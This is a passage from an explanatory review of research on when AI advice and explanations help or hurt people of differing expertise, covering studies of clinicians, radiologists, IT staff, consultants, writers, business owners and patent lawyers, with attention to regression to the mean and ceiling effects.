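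Seeing the separate verdicts made almost no difference when they disagreed. Participants were not told to treat a disagreement as a warning, so they may not have known how to interpret it, though the experiment did not test this. The explanations offered little guidance because each covered only its own evidence, and none addressed why the photographs and the technical details led to different verdicts.

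Mishra and colleagues report that participants who scored higher on a measure of car knowledge rejected wrong advice more often. These participants may have recognized the errors, or they may have been less willing to follow advice in general. The reported analysis covers only wrong advice, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Explanations that helped doctors

Several studies of doctors have found benefits from explanations, but in many of them, simply accepting the advice would look like good judgment. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) followed up the experiment in which radiologists and other physicians received accurate or inaccurate advice on chest X-rays. In the follow-up, 222 physicians received only correct advice, sometimes with marks on the X-ray showing where the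 abnormality was. The marks improved accuracy by 5.7% among physicians in internal and emergency medicine (*p* = 0.042) and by 3.4% among radiologists (*p* = 0.120).

The paper concludes that non-radiologists benefit considerably from explained advice. Only their improvement was statistically significant, but it was close enough to the radiologists' improvement that the difference may be due to chance. Radiologists also had less room to improve, and on the hardest case the marks seemed to help them a lot too.

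A mark on an X-ray can help people check advice by directing them to something they might have overlooked. It can also just make the advice more persuasive. The experiment gave only correct advice, so both effects would raise accuracy, and the results don't distinguish between them. The results do show that non-radiologists can use a good explanation, which counters the idea that only specialists benefit.

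In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, ten lung cancer experts and ten other physicians predicted patients' outcomes, first alone and then with a model that showed how much each factor had contributed to its prediction. Accuracy in predicting whether treatment would control the disease rose from 57% to 65%, and both groups became better at identifying the patients whose disease would be controlled. Nobody used the model without explanations, so some or all of this gain may have come from its predictions alone.

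#### Trust and accuracy in melanoma diagnosis

The 2023 melanoma study by Chanda and colleagues separated the effect of the AI's diagnosis from the effect of its explanation. In the study, 116 clinicians diagnosed images of moles and melanomas, first alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with both the diagnosis and an explanation. The explanation listed the features the AI had detected and marked them on the image. Unlike GPT-4V's reasons in the skin experiments above, these features were part of how the AI reached its answer, since it diagnosed melanoma when it found at least two warning signs.

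Clinicians' average accuracy rose from 66.2% to 72.3% when they saw only the AI's diagnosis, and to 73.2% when they also saw its explanation. The second increase could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.34). Even so, clinicians trusted the AI more and felt more confident in their own diagnoses when they saw the explanations. They also agreed with the AI slightly more often, in 79.5% of cases instead of 77.1%. When the AI was wrong, agreement rose from 63% to 68%, but this increase was not statistically significant.

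The explanations raised trust and confidence, but accuracy stayed almost the same. More trust is useful when the AI is reliable, but if the researchers had measured only trust and confidence, the explanations would have looked like a clear success even though they barely improved accuracy.

Clinicians with more experience of dermoscopy, the examination of skin with a magnifier, gained slightly more from the explanations (a correlation of 0.2). Those who rarely used dermoscopy had done best with the AI's diagnosis alone, and their accuracy fell most when the explanations were added. This fits the idea that people need knowledge to use an explanation, but the correlation is weak. Some of the fall may also be regression to the mean after an unusually good second phase.

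Even experts do not share one standard for checking such explanations. The clinicians also chose features to justify their own unaided diagnoses. On a scale from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical choices), the average overlap was 0.28 between two clinicians looking at the same image and 0.27 between a clinician and the AI. A doctor who disagrees with the AI's reasons might therefore disagree just as much with a colleague's.

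A later study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found a small benefit from explanations. Among 76 dermatologists, accuracy was 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% when explanations were added (*p* = 0.013). Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 did not change. This is some of the better evidence that explanations can help specialists more than the advice alone. But we can't tell from total accuracy whether they caught more of the AI's errors or accepted more of its correct answers.

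### When explanations improve discrimination

An explanation can help users tell correct advice from wrong advice only if it tends to look worse when the advice is wrong and users can see the difference. The written reasons for skin diagnoses largely did not meet the first condition, because GPT-4V had to justify whatever answer it was given. The mismatched bird explanations had visible flaws, but they still harmed non-experts more than experts. Better knowledge would help users with the bird explanations but much less with the skin diagnoses, because the features described in those were often present.

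Past research mostly suggests that explanations make people more likely to accept AI advice. In reviewing this research, Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that explanations did not improve performance beyond what the AI's predictions achieved alone. They also cite work by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, which found that seeing how a model reached its prediction could make people less likely to notice large errors. People may have paid attention to the model's reasoning and less to the case itself.

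Fok and Weld (2024) argue that explanations help mainly when people can use them to verify the AI's answer. This suggests that the most useful explanation depends on what the person can check. A radiologist can look at a marked spot on a scan and decide whether it is a tumor, while a patient can confirm only that the mark is there. For the patient, a reliable estimate of how likely the AI is to be right may be more useful than a detailed account of its reasons, because using the estimate requires no medical knowledge.

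However, people can spot some flaws in an explanation without domain knowledge. A novice can notice that two sentences contradict each other without knowing which one is true. In one experiment that Mishra and colleagues describe, inconsistencies within an explanation reduced people's reliance specifically on wrong answers. This doesn't protect novices when a wrong explanation is consistent.

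## Whether years of experience predict the benefit

The formula for the net change in accuracy does not guarantee that new staff gain the most from AI advice, or that the benefit shrinks with every year of experience. People with more experience tend to make fewer mistakes for advice to correct. Experience may also help them reject wrong advice, as it probably did for the most experienced mammogram readers in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, but it may make them reject more correct advice as well. The benefit could fall with experience, rise with it, or rise and then fall, depending on how quickly each of these three effects grows.

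### IT support staff

Allen and Choudhury (2022), in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, found that the benefit from AI advice rose and then fell as years of experience increased. They studied the IT department of a large Indian technology company, where staff solve the technical problems that other employees report in "help tickets". The department keeps more than 7,000 runbooks, which are sets of instructions for recurring problems, and finding the right one can take half an hour.

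A new tool compared the text of each ticket with the runbooks and listed the closest matches. Its top suggestion was right about 90% of the time. The user picked a runbook, checked settings such as the server address, corrected them if necessary, and let the tool carry out the instructions. A user who did not want any of the suggestions could release the ticket for someone to solve by hand later.

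Of the 154 staff who volunteered, 153 took part. Each had four hours to work on eight tickets, four by hand and four with the tool. In most cases the same four problems appeared in both sets, with small changes to details such as the user ID. The study therefore compares how each person worked on the same problems by hand and with the tool.

On average the tool made almost no difference. Staff solved 70% of tickets with it and 68% by hand. But Allen and Choudhury estimate that its effect differed greatly between people with more and less experience in IT.

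| Years in IT | Staff | Change in tickets solved with the tool | Same, counting only the first time a person saw each problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | 45 | −21 points | −29 points |
| 4 to 6 | 44 | +16 points | −1 point |
| 7 to 9 | 26 | +20 points | +21 points |
| 10 or more | 38 | −5 points | +5 points |

The loss among the newest staff and the gain among those with seven to nine years appear in both columns. The gain at four to six years is less certain because it disappears in the last column, though that estimate is imprecise. For the most experienced staff, both differences could easily be due to chance. In a smooth curve fitted to all the data, the benefit peaks at about seven years.

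#### Ability and aversion

Allen and Choudhury explain the curve by two opposing effects. The ability to judge the tool's suggestions grows quickly in the first few years and then levels off, while aversion to its advice keeps growing. The benefit therefore rises early in a career, when ability grows faster than aversion, and falls later, when aversion grows faster.

The tool's records show that when the top suggestion was right, staff rejected it about one time in six, usually by releasing the ticket. When it was wrong, they accepted it almost two-thirds of the time. They had the right runbook for 80% of tickets, but would have had it for 90% if they had always taken the top suggestion. They also failed to solve about one in nine of the tickets for which they had the right runbook, presumably because they left a setting wrong. So the experiment tested technical skill as well as the use of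 advice.

The least and the most experienced staff both released many tickets even when the tool had suggested the right runbook, apparently for different reasons. The least experienced released the harder tickets, which took colleagues at the same job level nine minutes longer to solve than the ones they attempted. The most experienced released easy and hard tickets alike. In interviews, newer staff said they had not known what to do with some tickets. Senior staff worried that they would damage connected systems and be held responsible. One said, "We cannot blindly run the executor script or runbook."

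These findings fit the explanation, but they are weaker evidence than the main comparison because they compare different people with each other, and because the explanation did not predict that the newest staff would do worse with the tool than by hand. Allen and Choudhury suggest, after the fact, that these staff could not tell whether a suggestion was right and thought a mistake would be costly, so they released the ticket. The scoring may have made their results look worse than they would be in practice, since a released ticket counted as unsolved, but at work the same person could have gone on to solve it by hand.

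The company also assigned tickets by job level, with three levels in all, so senior staff got different tickets from junior staff. Comparing each person with themselves removes differences in overall difficulty, but the same curve could appear if the tool worked best on mid-level tickets. That explanation is less likely because an analysis of the middle job level alone, about 43 people, found a similar curve. The tool was also about equally accurate at all three levels.

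The exact shape of the curve probably does not carry over to other jobs. Managers had strongly encouraged the volunteers to take part, nobody told them how accurate the tool was, and even the most experienced had no more than 15 years in IT. Allen and Choudhury expect a flatter curve where a tool is more accurate and people know it, and a steeper fall where experts feel a tool threatens their job. In fields such as geopolitical forecasting, where experience may add little skill, they suggest aversion could outweigh ability after far fewer years.

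### Practice and seniority

Years in a job can bring both practice at the task and a more senior position. Wang, Gao and Agarwal (2023), in *Friend or Foe?*, separated the two. They built an AI system for medical chart coding and studied how staff at a publicly traded company used it. Chart coders read patients' records and assign standard codes to what they find. The researchers measured practice by how much coding each person had done.

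Workers with more practice benefited more from the AI, but senior workers benefited less than junior ones. Wang and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to lower trust in AI, which they think comes from senior workers' broader responsibilities rather than seniority itself. The senior IT staff similarly spoke of having to answer for a system failure.

If practice raises the benefit and responsibility lowers it, total years could predict a larger benefit, a smaller one or no difference. Suppose one person has coded charts for ten years, and another coded them for three years and then managed other coders for seven. Both have ten years of experience, but these results suggest the first would gain more from the AI. *Artificial Intelligence Will Not Put You Out of Work* (2023), a summary from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, advises employers to consider the type of experience as well as the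 amount.

This study covered one company and measured productivity. People can become more productive with an AI without getting better at telling its right suggestions from its wrong ones.

### Radiologists reading chest X-rays

The largest test found no relationship between years of experience and the benefit from AI. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) analyzed the work of 140 radiologists who looked for 15 kinds of abnormality on chest X-rays, with and without AI. For each abnormality, the radiologist gave a probability from 0 to 100. The researchers measured error as the distance between this number and a reference probability based on specialists' opinions.

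AI made some radiologists more accurate and others less accurate. It reduced the average error by 1.4 points for the radiologist who gained most and increased it by 1.3 points for the one who lost most. These are sizable changes, since unaided errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points. But neither years of experience, nor a specialty in chest imaging, nor previous use of AI tools reliably predicted who would benefit.

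Yu and colleagues also combined all three characteristics to predict which radiologists would gain more. Error fell by 0.07 points in the group expected to gain more and by 0.09 in the other group. When the researchers instead divided the radiologists by how much they had actually gained, and corrected for chance variation, one half improved by 0.47 points and the other got worse by 0.36. Radiologists therefore do differ in how much they benefit, but the three characteristics did not predict which of them would benefit more.

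The study could have missed a modest effect of experience. It was also poorly suited to finding a rise followed by a fall, because Yu and colleagues compared radiologists who had up to six years of experience with those who had more. The same split would have hidden most of the curve among the IT staff. On average, those with up to six years solved about 3 points fewer tickets with the tool, and those with more solved about 5 points more. But within the first group, the gap between staff with up to three years and staff with four to six was 37 points. The radiology results are good evidence against a large, steady decline in benefit, but not against every kind of relationship.

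The AI's accuracy on a particular case mattered far more than which radiologist was reading it. When the AI's probability was within 20 points of the reference, radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points on average. In the rare cases when it was off by more than 80 points, their error rose by 17 points.

### Regression to the mean

Years of experience are only a rough guide to skill, so Yu and colleagues also asked whether radiologists who did badly without AI benefited more from it. The obvious test is misleading because people who score badly partly through bad luck tend to do better next time even without AI (regression to the mean).

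Suppose each of 100 doctors has a 70% chance of being right on any case. They read ten cases alone, then another ten with an AI whose advice they ignore. The table sorts them by their first score and shows the results we would expect.

| Right answers alone, out of ten | Doctors | Average alone | Average with the ignored AI | Apparent effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 15 | 46% | 70% | +24 points |
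| 6 to 8 | 70 | 70% | 70% | none |
| 9 or 10 | 15 | 92% | 70% | −22 points |

The AI seems to greatly help the weakest doctors and seriously harm the strongest, although it has no effect on anyone. The false effect is usually smaller than this, because real doctors differ in skill and longer tests reduce the role of luck. But it always makes weak performers seem to gain the most.

If researchers sorted the doctors on one set of cases and measured the benefit on another, all three groups would average 70% both with and without the AI. Ranking people by years of experience also avoids the problem, because bad luck on a test does not change how long someone has worked.

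When Yu and colleagues measured skill and benefit on the same cases, each additional point of unaided error was associated with about 0.36 points of additional benefit, a highly significant result. When they used separate cases, they found no reliable relationship, and the most accurate group's apparent loss with AI shrank from 1.1 points to 0.3, which could be due to chance. Radiologists who were better without AI generally remained better with it.

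#### Did software hinder the best mammogram readers?

An older, more worrying result has the same weakness. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalyzed an experiment in which 50 professionals each read 180 mammograms twice, once with software that marked suspicious areas and once without. Sixty of the mammograms showed cancer. The original researchers had found no significant average effect and no evidence that the software affected strong and weak readers differently.

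Povyakalo and colleagues scored each reader's unaided skill as the share of cancers the reader caught minus the share of healthy cases the reader wrongly flagged. With the software, the 44 weaker readers caught 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, but the six strongest readers caught 14.5 points fewer of the 15 harder ones.

One possible reason is that the software was weak on the harder cancers, where the best readers had most to contribute. It correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 harder ones, and the lack of a mark may have falsely reassured readers who would otherwise have been suspicious. However, when the researchers analyzed the marked and missed cancers separately, they found no significant effect on the strongest readers in either group.

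In this exploratory analysis, Povyakalo and colleagues first looked at how the effect varied, then divided strong readers from weak ones at the point where the effect seemed to change, which tends to exaggerate differences. They doubted that regression to the mean had much influence, because readers' skill scores were not significantly correlated with the share of cancers they caught.

But on the harder cancers, the six strongest readers had caught 40% without the software, compared with 29% for everyone else. If this lead was entirely luck, they would have fallen to about 31%, the average for all 50 readers, on any second reading. Regression to the mean could therefore account for as much as 10 of the 14.5 points. The rest amounts to about four readings out of 90. The study is weak evidence that AI hinders the best readers, but it gives a good reason to check whether it does.

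### How radiologists combine AI predictions with their own

The radiologists whom Yu and colleagues studied were part of a larger experiment that helps explain why AI helped some of them and not others. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports on all 227 participants and focuses on two broad kinds of abnormality, one in the lungs and one in and around the heart. The AI, an image-reading model from 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

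When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their own predictions moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but their average accuracy did not improve. Seeing the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, reduced their error by 4%.

Gains and losses cancel out in the average. Radiologists improved when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and got worse when the AI was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues also report that AI helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that nothing was wrong. This second pattern is less certain because the researchers used the radiologist's unaided answer both to group the readings and as the baseline, so regression to the mean would produce something similar.

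To find out what radiologists were doing with the predictions, the researchers fitted a model based on odds. Let *E* be the strength of the AI's evidence, meaning how many times likelier its prediction would be if the abnormality were present than if it were absent. The best-fitting version of the model is then

log(final odds) = 0.26 × log(*E*) + 0.88 × log(own odds)

The correct way to combine two independent pieces of evidence is to give each a weight of 1. These radiologists gave their own opinion nearly full weight and the AI about a quarter of the correct weight. For example, if a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of an abnormality and the AI provides independent evidence with a strength of 16, the radiologist's estimate should rise to 80%. With the estimated weights, it would rise to only about 38%.

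Giving the AI too little weight cannot by itself explain why its predictions sometimes did harm, because even a small adjustment in the right direction is an improvement. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists also counted evidence twice when they and the AI had drawn it from the same X-ray, which is the mistake in Kong and colleagues' model.

For instance, a prediction of 30% for a rare abnormality looks like evidence that it is present, but the AI may be reacting to a faint shadow that the radiologist has already noticed and dismissed. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their own estimates, although they would have done better to lower them. Because of these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases would be better left to either the radiologist or the AI alone.

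The weights varied among radiologists, 48% of whom became more accurate with AI. This may explain why years of experience predicted so little. Reading thousands of X-rays may teach someone a lot about lungs without teaching them how much of an AI's evidence they already have. But the researchers did not test whether experience changes the weights.

*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) did find two predictors of the benefit in part of the same data, which covered 68 radiologists who read the same cases with and without AI. Radiologists who were less accurate without AI gained more from it, and so did those whose confidence was better calibrated. The calibration result fits the example of Anna and Ben, who differed only in how well they recognized when they were guessing.

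The result for unaided accuracy conflicts with Yu and colleagues' finding. The two analyses share only 33 radiologists, and Martin's 11,420 comparisons appear to cover just the two broad abnormalities, compared with 15 kinds in the earlier study. Regression to the mean can also exaggerate the link between low ability and large gains. It is therefore still unsettled, even within a single experiment, whether weaker radiologists benefit more.

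### No room to improve

Ceiling effects can also make experts appear to use advice badly. Suppose an AI leads everyone to correct half of their errors. A novice who is right 60% of the time rises to 80%, while an expert who is right 96% of the time rises to 98%. The novice gains ten times as many points, but both responded to the advice in the same way.

An expert whose work consists of cases like these would indeed gain little from the AI, and an employer might reasonably give it to someone else first. But the small gain doesn't mean that the expert resists advice or would gain little from it on other cases. On a harder set where the expert is right only 70% of the time, the same response to advice would add 15 points.

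A single easy test can produce both a ceiling effect and regression to the mean. Low scorers are more likely than high scorers to have had bad luck that won't repeat, and they have more room to improve. Both effects make the benefit appear to fall as skill rises.

People with more years of experience are not always more accurate, so they can have more room to improve with AI advice. *Effect of spatial resolution on the diagnostic performance of machine-learning radiomics model* (2025), a study of lung cancer scans, tested two radiologists. The one with 26 years of experience improved significantly with an AI model's help, while the one with 15 years did not. The less experienced radiologist had been more accurate to begin with, so the paper suggests a ceiling effect. Two radiologists are too few to establish a pattern.

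Small studies can also provide weak evidence for the simpler view that beginners gain most. In *The virtual reference radiologist* (2024), correct diagnoses increased most among radiologists with little experience. But AI assistance raised the total only from 181 to 188 out of 240, a difference that could be due to chance. With only seven more correct diagnoses across all experience levels, a few cases could change which group gained most.

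*Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis* (2026), a meta-analysis of AI for a three-dimensional form of mammography, found no significant improvement for junior or senior radiologists. It therefore provides little evidence about which group AI helps more.

People who gain equally from advice overall could still use it differently. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a 2026 experiment by Song and colleagues in which ten readers interpreted 100 chest scans with suggestions and reasons from language models. The researchers concluded that expertise may protect readers from persuasive but wrong reasons.

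*Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures* (2026), another meta-analysis, found that junior doctors diagnosed fractures less accurately than senior doctors when both used AI, but only after accounting for whether they were reading X-rays or more detailed scans. On its own, seniority did not significantly predict accuracy with AI. Neither result shows who benefited more, because both concern doctors' accuracy with AI rather than how much AI improved it. Junior doctors could have improved much more than senior doctors and still have been less accurate.

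## Advice in business, writing and legal work

Most of the experiments so far asked questions with a right answer, but much professional work has none. Two good marketing plans, or two good replies to an angry customer, may have little in common. AI advice on such work usually comes as a draft or a list of ideas, which a person can accept, edit or throw away. Researchers can't count how many answers the advice corrected or spoiled, so they compare the finished work of people with and without AI.

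Studies of AI advice in business, writing and legal work mainly measure output per hour, rated quality (what judges think of the work) and correctness (whether its facts and recommendations hold up). A gain in one does not guarantee a gain in another. Suppose an AI helps a consultant write a persuasive report in half the usual time, but the report advises a client to close its most promising shop. The report might be rated highly, but the client would have been better off with a clumsy one that named the right shop to close.

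### Everyday writing

In a 2023 experiment by Noy and Zhang, ChatGPT made weak writers both better and faster, but strong writers only faster. The 453 college-educated professionals each did two writing tasks typical of their jobs, and some were randomly chosen to get ChatGPT for the second. They took 17 minutes on average, compared with 27 for the others, and graders gave them 4.5 out of 7, compared with 3.8. With ChatGPT, people who had done badly on the first task gained one or two points, while those who had done well kept their high grades and saved about ten minutes. Autor (2026) presents the main results in the lecture slides *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*.

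Among people without ChatGPT, each extra point on the first task went with 0.41 extra points on the second, compared with only 0.14 among people with ChatGPT. Regression to the mean does not explain this difference, because people without ChatGPT who had the same first grades would have regressed just as much.

The grades probably converged because so many people handed in ChatGPT's work. A third of those who had it reported submitting its text unedited, and most of those who edited it changed little. On average, they scored no higher than ChatGPT's raw output. The tasks suited this approach because they called for clear, fairly generic writing. They didn't require precise facts or knowledge of a particular company, so the experiment hardly tested correctness.

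AI also narrowed the gap between people with more and less education in an experiment by Cruces and colleagues (2026), in which 1,174 adults in Argentina worked on a business problem. Education is only a rough guide to what someone knows about business, but without AI, the more educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher. With AI, its lead was 0.14, small enough to be due to chance. The less educated more often copied the AI's whole answer (70% compared with 60%), while the more educated gave it more specific instructions and more often mixed its text with their own.

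Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) saw a similar difference among 20 professionals in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*. Experts more often broke a task into parts, steered the AI and reviewed its output critically, while novices more often delegated the work and copied the result. But people who worked in ways that preserved their own understanding tended to complete less of the task, so their care would look like poor performance in a study that measured only output.

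### Customer support and consulting

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied customer support agents who used an AI that suggested replies. Newer and less skilled agents had the largest gains in output per hour. ZR Research's *Who the Agent Rewards* reports a gain of roughly a third for these agents and little change for the most experienced. The researchers suggest that the AI had learned the best agents' methods and passed them on to everyone else. If so, it was advising the best agents to do what they already did.

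*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group were tested with GPT-4, both on tasks the AI did well and on one where it misled people. The journal article appeared in March 2026, but the working paper came out in September 2023, according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026). GPT-4 is now several generations old.

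Dell'Acqua and colleagues report that on tasks suited to GPT-4, consultants who could use it completed 12% more, worked 25% faster and produced work that graders rated 40% higher. Consultants who had been below average improved by 43%, and those above average by 17%, according to ZR Research.

Percentages can make such a gap look wider than it is. If a weaker consultant rises from 3 points to 4.3 and a stronger one from 6 to 7, the weaker one has gained 43% and the stronger one 17%, but their gains differ by only 0.3 points. Regression to the mean may also have widened the gap if the researchers measured improvement from the same scores they used to sort the consultants.

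The researchers chose another task because GPT-4 could not do it reliably. On this task, consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the correct answer than those without it. An employer who measured only speed and quality ratings on the easier tasks would not have expected this result.

The gains of 43% and 17% come from tasks that suited the AI, so they do not show whether stronger consultants were better at noticing its mistakes. The weaker consultants were also not novices, since a leading firm had hired all of them.

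### Small businesses in Kenya

Otis and colleagues gave small business owners in Kenya access to an AI mentor that answered questions about running a business. Owners whose businesses were already doing well gained from it, while owners of weaker businesses did worse than similar owners without the mentor.

This experiment judged advice by how the business did afterward, which is a harder test than a grader's opinion because a plan can read well and still lose money. But how well a business was doing beforehand is a rough measure of its owner's knowledge. A struggling owner may understand the trade well but have a bad location or no savings. Someone without savings may also be unable to carry out good advice properly, or to recover from an idea that fails.

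### Three months with patent lawyers

Good writing and correctness are hard to separate in patent law because a patent's claims define exactly what it protects. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience* that a polished sentence can still describe the technology wrongly or claim the wrong scope.

In *Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?*, Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues (2026) followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms for three months. They randomly assigned 90 of the lawyers to receive an AI writing assistant from Google, while the other 43 kept their usual legal tools. The assistant could rewrite passages, comment on a draft from several points of view and look for inconsistencies. They classed lawyers with at least seven years' experience as senior.

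In the study described in *Prior expertise may determine whether AI builds skills or substitutes for them* (Dolan, 2026), the lawyers wrote claims and a description for an invention after 10 days and again after 90, and only the AI group could use the assistant. After 90 days, they also did a "redlining" task without any AI, in which they marked up and corrected an AI-generated patent draft that contained many errors. Patent attorneys at an independent firm graded all the work on criteria such as technical accuracy and enforceability, without knowing who had used the assistant.

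| Task | Lawyers who finished (AI group, control group) | Average lead of the AI group |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting with the assistant, after 10 days | 70, 35 | 0.34 standard deviations |
| Drafting with the assistant, after 90 days | 67, 31 | 0.38 standard deviations |
| Redlining without AI, after 90 days | 62, 29 | 0.32 standard deviations |

The numbers of lawyers come from Park's Korean summary of the paper, *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (2026). The overall redlining result comes from The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026), a newsletter.

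#### Drafts with the assistant

The AI assistant improved the lawyers' drafts mainly by reducing the number of weak ones. Junior lawyers appeared to gain more than senior lawyers, but the difference was not statistically significant. Lawyers with AI finished the first drafting task about ten minutes sooner than the control group, which took about 110 minutes. This proportional saving was much smaller than the one in Noy and Zhang's experiment with ChatGPT.

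An earlier study of GPT-4 by Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) found a clearer difference by skill. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, GPT-4 made participants more efficient at legal tasks but improved the quality of their work only if they were less skilled.

#### Redlining without it

When nobody could use AI, senior lawyers who had used the assistant for three months scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than senior lawyers in the control group. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average than other juniors. In written comments for *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Autor called AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer". He argued that only lawyers who already had a good mental model of the work could build on it.

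The data offer little support for either half of that description. Juniors' larger gain in drafting and smaller gain in redlining could both be due to chance. Park notes that only 24 juniors completed the redlining task, seven of them in the control group. The margin of error for juniors is therefore roughly 0.9 standard deviations either way, so the true effect on them could be as large as the estimated effect on seniors, or it could be a substantial loss.

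The juniors' scores were also more spread out in the AI group, with fewer mediocre scores and more good and poor ones than among the control juniors. Dolan reports that the researchers suggested AI was a springboard for some juniors and a cushion for others. But seven control lawyers are too few to show how much juniors' scores normally vary.

The gain among seniors could also come from learning where AI-generated drafts tend to go wrong, which is a narrower skill than legal judgment. They had spent three months reading AI-generated text, and the redlining task was to correct an AI-generated draft. The skill is useful, but it might not help them as much with a colleague's draft. The AI group also received extra training materials on using the assistant for patent work.

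The plan that Autor (2025) registered in *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* included a redlining test in both rounds and allowed for up to 350 participants, but the researchers gave the test only after 90 days. Testing at the start as well would have made the result more precise, because they could then have measured each lawyer's improvement. About a third of the lawyers in each group dropped out before completing everything, but the dropouts in one group may have differed in ability from those in the other.

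Google's involvement is another reason for some caution. Lichtenberg reports that Google ran the study and paid its direct costs, and that all six of Autor's co-authors work there. The participating firms also draft patents for Google. The independent grading protects against favoritism in the scores, but not against biased choices in the design and analysis.

### Skills after using AI

Novices can learn from AI and later apply what they learned without its help. Midwest Frontier AI describes a trial by Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz with about 100 second- and third-year law students. Some used Gemini 2.5 Pro from the start, and others used it only to edit their final text. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, students who used AI to pull together the legal materials did better when they later applied the rules alone, because the AI had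 helped them understand the rules. The researchers had expected these students to struggle with that task.

This result is consistent with the patent experiment, because the law students used AI to study particular rules and then applied the same rules, whereas the patent lawyers had to review a new document. AI can help a novice understand one case without making the novice better at the next. In the trial, stronger writers' work also sometimes got worse after AI revision.

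Experienced professionals don't always improve after using AI either. Autor discusses a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 19 experienced endoscopists at four centers in Poland. In the three months before the centers introduced AI, the doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The study had no comparison centers, so something else may explain the drop, such as a change in the patients. But it is a reason not to assume that experience protects people from losing skill.

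### Which steps the AI covers

Whether novices or experts gain more from a tool may depend on which steps of a job it covers, as in the gold-mining example from *Do Prediction Technologies Help Novices or Experts More?* On this account, novices gain most when the tool covers steps that experts already do well, and experts gain most when it covers steps that even they find hard.

Suppose a job requires both a sound draft and the right final decisions about it, and the AI helps only with the draft.

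| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Makes the right final decisions | 50% | 90% |
| **Routine job** | | |
| Sound draft, alone → with AI | 40% → 80% | 80% → 80% |
| Whole job succeeds, alone → with AI | 20% → 40% | 72% → 72% |
| **Unfamiliar job** | | |
| Sound draft, alone → with AI | 20% → 60% | 20% → 60% |
| Whole job succeeds, alone → with AI | 10% → 30% | 18% → 54% |

Only the novice gains on the routine job. The AI improves both people's drafts equally on the unfamiliar job, but the expert's chance of success rises by 36 percentage points and the novice's by 20. Both become three times as likely to succeed, so a study that reported only relative improvements would show no difference between them.

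The customer support study fits this account well because the AI supplied what the best agents already knew. Noy and Zhang's experiment is an even simpler case, in which the AI did nearly the whole task, so participants could add little through their own skill.

The consultants' results only partly fit this account. On the tasks that suited GPT-4, weaker consultants gained more, as the account predicts if the AI did what stronger consultants could already do. But the account assumes that people use an AI only where it helps, and on the misleading task many consultants evidently relied on GPT-4 for a step it did badly. Recognizing which steps to leave to the AI is therefore a separate step, and the experiment does not show whether stronger consultants were better at it.

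The account explains less of the patent lawyers' results. It can explain why juniors might gain more in drafting, but the redlining task measured what people had learned, not what the AI was contributing at the time. A possible extension is that senior lawyers practiced their judgment whenever they evaluated a suggestion, while some juniors simply accepted it, but the experiment did not test this.

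The account is also too easy to fit to results after the fact. If novices gain, one can say the AI covered the steps experts are good at, and if experts gain, that it covered the other steps. To test the account properly, researchers would measure how good each person is at each step before anyone uses the AI, and then predict who will benefit.

A rival explanation is that who benefits depends on whether the AI can work alone. In Ide and Talamàs's (2025) economic model, as Autor explains it, an AI that only gives advice mainly benefits the least knowledgeable people. An AI that works independently mainly benefits the most knowledgeable, who can supervise a lot of it, while the least knowledgeable have to compete with it. Customer support fits the model, but the Kenyan mentor only gave advice and still left the weaker businesses worse off. One experiment can't refute the model, though, because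 it is about income across a whole economy. Autor calls it elegant but "profoundly reductive".

Employers can't use either account to predict what will happen to junior staff. In most of these experiments, everyone did the same tasks, but Lichtinger points out in *AI Narrows Performance Gaps* that juniors and seniors usually do different work. A junior lawyer may draft memos while a partner advises clients. If AI can write most of the memos, juniors may gain the most in an experiment and still have less to do at work.

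### When choosing is the hard part

In some work, good suggestions are easy to get but hard to choose among. The clearest example in *Do Prediction Technologies Help Novices or Experts More?* comes from drug discovery and does not involve AI. Researchers scan the genes of people with a disease and publish a list of mutations that are unusually common among them. These lists give drug companies leads, but Tranchero (2023) found that about 85% of the links between a gene and a disease did not hold up in later studies.

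All companies could read the same published lists, but some used them better than others. Companies that had published research on a gene filed more patents after a reported link to that gene if the link later held up, but not if it turned out to be false. Companies in general often pursued false links as well as true ones. Knowledge of the gene was valuable because readers of the list had to choose for themselves which links to pursue.

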